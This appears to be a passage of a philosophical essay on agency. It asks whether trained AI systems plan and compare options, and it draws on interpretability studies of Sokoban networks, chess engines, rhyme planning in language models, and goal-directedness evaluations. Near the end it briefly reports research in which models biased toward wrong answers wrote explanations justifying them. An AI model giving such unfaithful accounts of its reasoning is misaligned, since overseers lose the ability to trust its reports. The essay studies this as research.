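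*Architects of Our Own Experience* (Evans 2024) restates Ismael's account in terms of predictive processing. It describes the self-governing agent as a system that minimises prediction errors, adjusts their precision, models itself, and selects policies that extend over time. For Evans, the fullest kind of freedom is deliberately changing one's own cognitive processes, for example by shaping what one attends to. This describes how an agent could alter her own reference values and precisions. But she could alter them foolishly, say by training herself to ignore every reading that disappoints her, and a reduction in prediction error wouldn't show that she had done well.

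### Doing without the "ought"

A defender of control loops could reply that we don't need a separate standard of rationality. Higher loops set the reference values of lower ones, and evolution or learning sets the values at the top. This *eliminativist* answer can still give the word "faulty" a meaning. *Two teleological creation myths* notes that psychologists often attribute functions to mental faculties. A faculty has a purpose that it ought to fulfill, and natural selection can explain this without a designer. Roughly, an effect is a trait's function if producing it was beneficial in the past. A heart that doesn't pump is defective in this sense, whatever its owner believes or wants.

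Some accounts of agency extend such norms to very simple creatures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by Barandiaran and colleagues (2009) on which a bacterium has the goal of continuing to exist, though it doesn't represent that goal. A thermostat doesn't maintain itself, so its standards have to come from the people who built it and use it.

The eliminativist can even explain the difference between the thermostat and the gardener. The broken part was inside the thermostat but outside the gardener, whose eyes, memory and habits of trust all worked as they should. If she had ignored the fact that a reading was stuck for three days, the eliminativist could say that some mechanism for noticing such things had failed.

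This works as long as bad choices come from malfunctions, but some don't. Suppose that, for our ancestors, a rustle in the bushes meant a predator 5% of the time, that running away did 1 unit of harm, and that staying near a predator did 100. Running did less harm on average than staying, 1 unit against 5, so evolution could have favoured a reflex to run. Now a woman hears a rustle just after watching her brother walk into the bushes, and her evidence makes a predator only 0.1% likely. Staying has an expected harm of 0.1, compared with 1 for running, but she runs. The reflex did what evolution selected it to do. Perhaps another mechanism should have restrained it, but evolution and her own learning may never have produced one. In that case nothing in her malfunctioned, yet she chose the worse option given her own evidence and goals.

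An eliminativist can't call a choice irrational when every mechanism behind it worked properly. Functions provide a standard for mechanisms, based on what those mechanisms did in the past, whereas the rational standard applies to a single act and depends on the agent's evidence and aims at the time. Money pumps might explain why wasteful patterns of behaviour tend to die out, but they would no longer give the trader a reason to change her preferences.

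Giving up guidance is a greater loss than giving up criticism of a person's ultimate goals, because most decision theorists don't criticise those goals either. If the gardener wonders whether to trust a reading of 16, it doesn't help her to know which of her loops will win. An eliminativist could tell her that gardeners who check a stuck thermometer lose fewer orchids. But to use that information, she has to ask what would happen if she checked and if she didn't, and which result she would prefer.

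## Do trained AI systems compare options inside, or only run learned responses?

Developers rarely write the decision procedure of a modern AI system. Instead, a training algorithm repeatedly adjusts a neural network so that its behaviour scores better on a set of tasks. Only the behaviour affects the score, so training may produce a network that compares options or one that has simply learned a good response to each kind of situation.

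The two networks could behave identically throughout training and differ afterwards. Suppose a delivery robot always takes the east corridor, the shorter way to the lift. When someone blocks that corridor for the first time, a robot that compares routes can switch to the west corridor at once, but a robot with a stored response will keep driving up to the obstacle until further training changes the response. Changing the goal can also distinguish the two, as the devaluation test does with rats. But such tests are hard to devise for a network trained on millions of situations, because a situation that looks new to the experimenter may closely resemble something in the training data.

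The AI safety researcher Abram Demski distinguishes two kinds of optimisation in his essay *Selection vs Control*. A *selection* process can try any candidate and get a score for it, and only the final output matters. A *control* process, such as the guidance system of a heat-seeking missile, follows a single path on which every move counts. The missile may have a simple model of where its target is, but it probably computes its course from a formula without comparing courses. In these terms, a chooser is a controller with a selection process inside it. A chess program is an example, since it can't take back a move but selects each one by searching through many.

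Training selects among networks rather than acts. Demski points out that people very often design effective controllers by searching for them, so a search during training doesn't imply that the finished network searches. He was responding to an essay that counted a system as an optimiser only if it searches through possibilities for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. He worries that this definition leaves out powerful controllers, which could do serious damage without planning it. He also thinks systems become "agent-like" somewhere before they start to search, though he says he is somewhat confused about how decision theory applies to things in the world.

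### What a capable agent's choices reveal

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent is good enough at a wide enough range of multi-step goals, an observer who gives it goals can learn how its environment works from its choices alone, without looking inside the agent.

In an invented example that follows their proof, a robot faces a sticky door that opens on 70% of pushes. The observer asks the robot to press a green or red button and then push the door ten times. The robot succeeds if it presses green and the door opens at most k times, or if it presses red and the door opens more than k times.

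| k | Chance of success, green | Chance of success, red | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Red |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Red |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Green |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Green |

A robot that always presses the better button switches from red to green when k reaches 7, so the observer can estimate that the door opens on 7 pushes out of 10. An imperfect robot still has to press the buttons in the table if it achieves every goal at least 90% as often as the best possible agent, because the wrong button would succeed at most 62% as often as the right one. The observer can repeat the procedure for every action in every state to build a model of the whole environment.

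Let p be the true probability that an action leads from one particular state to another. Let n be the *depth* of the goals, the number of sub-goals the agent has to achieve in sequence, and let δ be its greatest failure rate relative to the best possible agent. The error in the observer's estimate of p is then at most

√(2p(1 − p)/((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

A goal involving a hundred pushes of the door has depth 201, because the button counts for one and each push with its result counts for two. With δ at 0.1, the error is at most 0.048. If the agent can manage goals of depth 2,001, the error is at most 0.046 even with δ at 0.9. But the model may miss rare events. If an action has a 1% chance of causing an accident, the maximum error at depth 201 with δ at 0.1 is slightly more than 1 percentage point, so the agent could behave as if the accident were impossible.

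The theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment, that there are finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and that the probabilities never change. The agent must also be deterministic and able to handle goals with more than one step. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is good only at goals it must reach on the next step, no procedure can recover even a rough estimate of the probabilities from its choices. They also trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee didn't apply, but the average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

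*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments they can't fully observe. For random agents in a fully observed environment, the proof requires δ to be below one half, because otherwise a robot could qualify without knowing anything about the door. If it picked a button by tossing a coin, it would succeed half the time, whatever k was, and therefore at least half as often as the best agent. Randomness also makes the estimate less exact. For the hundred pushes with δ at 0.1, the limit on its error rises from 0.048 to 0.074.

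These results avoid the thermostat problem, where many combinations of belief and penalty fitted the same gain, because here the observer sets the goal and has only the model to find. They are also stronger than the good regulator theorem, whose "model" may be a single response to every state. Kennaway's claim that a controller needs no model may be true of a thermostat with one target, but an agent that can pursue many long-term goals must at least have learned the information that a model would contain.

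But the robot need not use that information to compare anything. It might have a stored rule, "press red if k is 6 or less, and otherwise green", and the observer would still recover the figure of 0.7. Richens and colleagues say they have proved only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it. Finding out whether it does requires examining the agent's internal computations.

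### Plans in a puzzle-playing network

Some systems compare options because their designers built the comparison in. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, has a learned model of its environment and a search procedure that uses the model to find the actions with the best long-term results. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar comparison in a network designed without a model or a search procedure.

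The network plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid with walls. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless move can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. It learned from 250 million moves, with rewards for good play. Similar networks play Sokoban better than MuZero does.

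Bush and colleagues trained *probes*, simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's internal activity. For each square, one probe predicted whether the player would later step onto it and from which direction, and another predicted whether a box would leave it and in which direction. Both did much better than probes given only the board. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

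Bush and colleagues then tested whether these routes affect the moves. They designed puzzles with a short route and a long one, either for the player or for a box. They altered the network's activity to represent "never" on the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. As a control, they changed the activity by the same amount in random directions. The table shows how often the network then solved the puzzle by the long route.

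| Change to the network's activity | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route, from the probe | 95% | 90% | 99% |
| Player's route, random | 34% | 30% | 28% |
| Box's route, from the probe | 56% | 73% | 81% |
| Box's route, random | 32% | 31% | 4% |

Changes based on the probes worked more often than random changes in every layer, though the results for random changes varied widely from one set to another. So the routes help produce the moves.

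The network also solved more puzzles when Bush and colleagues made it stand still for the first five steps. The board didn't change during that time, so there would be no reason to expect an improvement if the network only had a fixed response to each board, but a network still working out a route should benefit. Over those steps, the routes became more accurate predictions of what the network would do. The benefit of the extra time developed during training as the routes became easier to read, and early versions of the network gained little from it.

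We can be less sure that the network compares routes than that it has them. Bush and colleagues show cases in which it seems to draw a simple route, detect that it won't work, and replace it with a longer one. But these are individual examples, and the interventions test the effect of a plan rather than how the network arrived at it.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains more of the mechanism in a Sokoban network that also learned without a built-in planner. Parts of the network's internal state store the direction in which a box will move from each square. Connections between these parts encode how each action changes a position, so the network has learned some of the rules of its world. These connections extend routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. An obstacle produces negative values that spread back along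 the route and erase its last few steps, which allows another route to replace it.

This resembles the competition between possible movements that Cisek proposed for the brain. The network does more than run a stored response, because it works out what a push would lead to and abandons routes that fail. But this looks more like eliminating bad routes than scoring several and taking the best. Sokoban is also deterministic, so the network never has to weigh a likely small gain against an unlikely disaster, and its success is no evidence that a trained network calculates expected utilities. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in another kind of network and another game, but we don't yet know whether an ordinary network can learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

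Chess provided earlier evidence. In the engine Leela Chess Zero, a network assigns an initial probability to every legal move and estimates who will win. A search then examines moves with higher probabilities or better estimates more often, and the engine plays the move it has examined most. The network also plays well without the search. Jenner and colleagues (2024) studied it this way in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* and reported that it had learned to look ahead.

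*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a later study of the same network, argues that learned priors override this look-ahead. If so, the network can compute where a move leads and still play a different one out of something like habit. Overtrained rats showed a similar gap between what they knew and what they did. In such cases, an observer who found the look-ahead and concluded that the network was a chooser would predict the wrong move. Learned responses also affect the full engine. If the network gives a strong move a very low prior, the search may examine that move too rarely to reveal its strength.

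### Rhymes prepared in advance

A language model writes one word, or part of a word, at a time. In an example Anthropic published, its model Claude 3.5 Haiku continues the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model could have written most of the second line before looking for a rhyme, or picked the rhyme first and written the line to reach it.

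Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found evidence that a language model writing the second line of a rhyming couplet starts with the rhyme. At the line break before the second line, part of the model's internal activity represents "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed this activity, the model much more often ended the line with another rhyme, such as "habit". The words before the rhyme changed too, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". Inserting a representation of "green" made the model end the line with that word, although it doesn't rhyme.

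In this example the model prepares a word in advance, and the experiments show that this word affects the line. "Rabbit" works much like a reference value in Powers's theory. To be a chooser, the model would have to estimate how the line would turn out with "rabbit" and with "habit", and take the better one. The experiments don't show whether it selected the word this way.

Lindsey and colleagues relied on a few examples from one model that outsiders can't inspect, so three studies from 2026 looked for the same thing in open models. The studies disagree about how common it is. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. They measured the average difference in a model's internal activity between lines that end in one rhyme and lines that end in another. When they added this difference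 to the activity at the end of a first line, the model usually switched to the second rhyme and changed the words leading up to it to fit. They conclude that such planning is universal and present even in the smallest models.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, used probes to read the coming rhyme from activity at the line break in the largest models of three families. They then replaced this activity with activity from a line with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this made the model use the other rhyme in up to 63% of samples. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it made almost no difference. Those two models still took the rhyme from the last word of the first line, so they had represented the rhyme at the line break without relying on it there.

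The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In most of their models, Maar and colleagues changed the activity at the last word of the first line, and changes at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. A change at the last word may simply alter the sound that the model later uses to produce a rhyme, which would change the rhyme even without planning. The stronger evidence for planning is therefore that the words before the new rhyme fit it.

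Maar and colleagues tested whether models plan a rhyme in advance by deleting a couplet's first line and the last word of its second, then asking the model to supply the missing word. Every model supplied words with the original rhyme more often than chance. But *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) found little sign of such planning in Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. When a larger model was steered towards a new rhyme, it was just as likely to produce that rhyme after a line written for the old rhyme as after one written for the new. The models mostly began the second line with little planning and retrieved the rhyming sound near the end.

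Shorter plans are easier to find. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to write "a" or "an" before it writes the profession. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 14B represents "accountant" in advance and uses this to write "an". When they removed the representation, the model did worse. The two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, wrote "a" every time. A stored response perfectly predicts which article these two models write, but it would fail for the larger model, which chooses the article based on the word it is going to write next.

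None of these studies covers the most capable models of 2026, and Hanna and Ameisen find that planning increases with model size. They also suggest why ordinary training on text may do little to encourage planning. During that training, a model that wrongly predicts "a" still receives the correct "an" before it predicts the next word, so the mistake doesn't carry over. A model that learns by acting has to continue from its own mistakes, so its training encourages planning more.

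Models can also compare options in writing before they answer. An agent might list three ways to repair a program, describe what each would lead to, and pick the second. The written comparison may not have produced the choice, even though the agent looks like a chooser. Maar and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers biased models towards wrong answers, and the models often wrote explanations that justified those answers. Other researchers found the same in newer models designed to reason before answering. One could test whether the comparison matters by changing an estimate in the written list and seeing whether the choice changes.

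### Preferences and goals

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) computed utilities from language models' stated preferences. They report that the models have coherent systems of values that go beyond repeating the biases in their training data. Their tests included whether the preferences fit expected utility theory and whether the models represent utilities internally.

Coherent preferences are enough to justify describing a model as if it maximized utility, but they are much weaker evidence that it compares outcomes, because it could have learned consistent answers from its training text. Even if a model represents utility internally, that representation might not affect what it does, just as Qwen and Llama represent rhymes that they don't use.

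Researchers also disagree about how coherent such systems' preferences are. Richens and colleagues cite 2024 work by Raman and others as evidence that most current systems don't satisfy the usual axioms of rational choice. If a model's answers changed with the wording of a question, as people's did in Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, utilities computed from one wording wouldn't predict its choices under another. A model's stated preference might also differ from the outcome it brings about when it can act.

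In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt and colleagues (2025) look at what models do. They define goal-directedness as a model's willingness to use its abilities in pursuit of a goal, which separates a model that can't do something from one that doesn't try. Suppose a task requires a model to measure some blocks and then build the tallest tower it can. If the model succeeds at each step 90% of the time (the figures here are invented), it should complete the whole task about 81% of the time. If it manages only 50%, something other than ability is lowering its success rate. Everitt and colleagues tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on four main tasks and found that most were not fully goal-directed.

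The result makes it risky to predict a model's behaviour from its goal and abilities alone. If we describe the model as a chooser, we assume it will do whatever it estimates to be best, so we will overestimate a model that measures each block once and starts building. However, a chooser could also behave this way if it had a reason to avoid measuring that the experimenter didn't know about, just as the participants who kept working for a snack had a hidden reason, which was that they wanted to take it home.

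*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests one agent under several kinds of change and uses probes to look for information about the goal in its internal activity. The agent coped with changes that left the task equally difficult, and with goals that required it to achieve something else first. A fixed list of responses to familiar situations would probably have failed in those cases, so describing the agent as a chooser predicts its behaviour better there. But the agent was also sensitive to goal-like cues that were irrelevant to its task. An agent that compared its options only by how well they served the task would have ignored those cues, so a learned response to anything that looks like a goal better predicts this agent's behaviour there.
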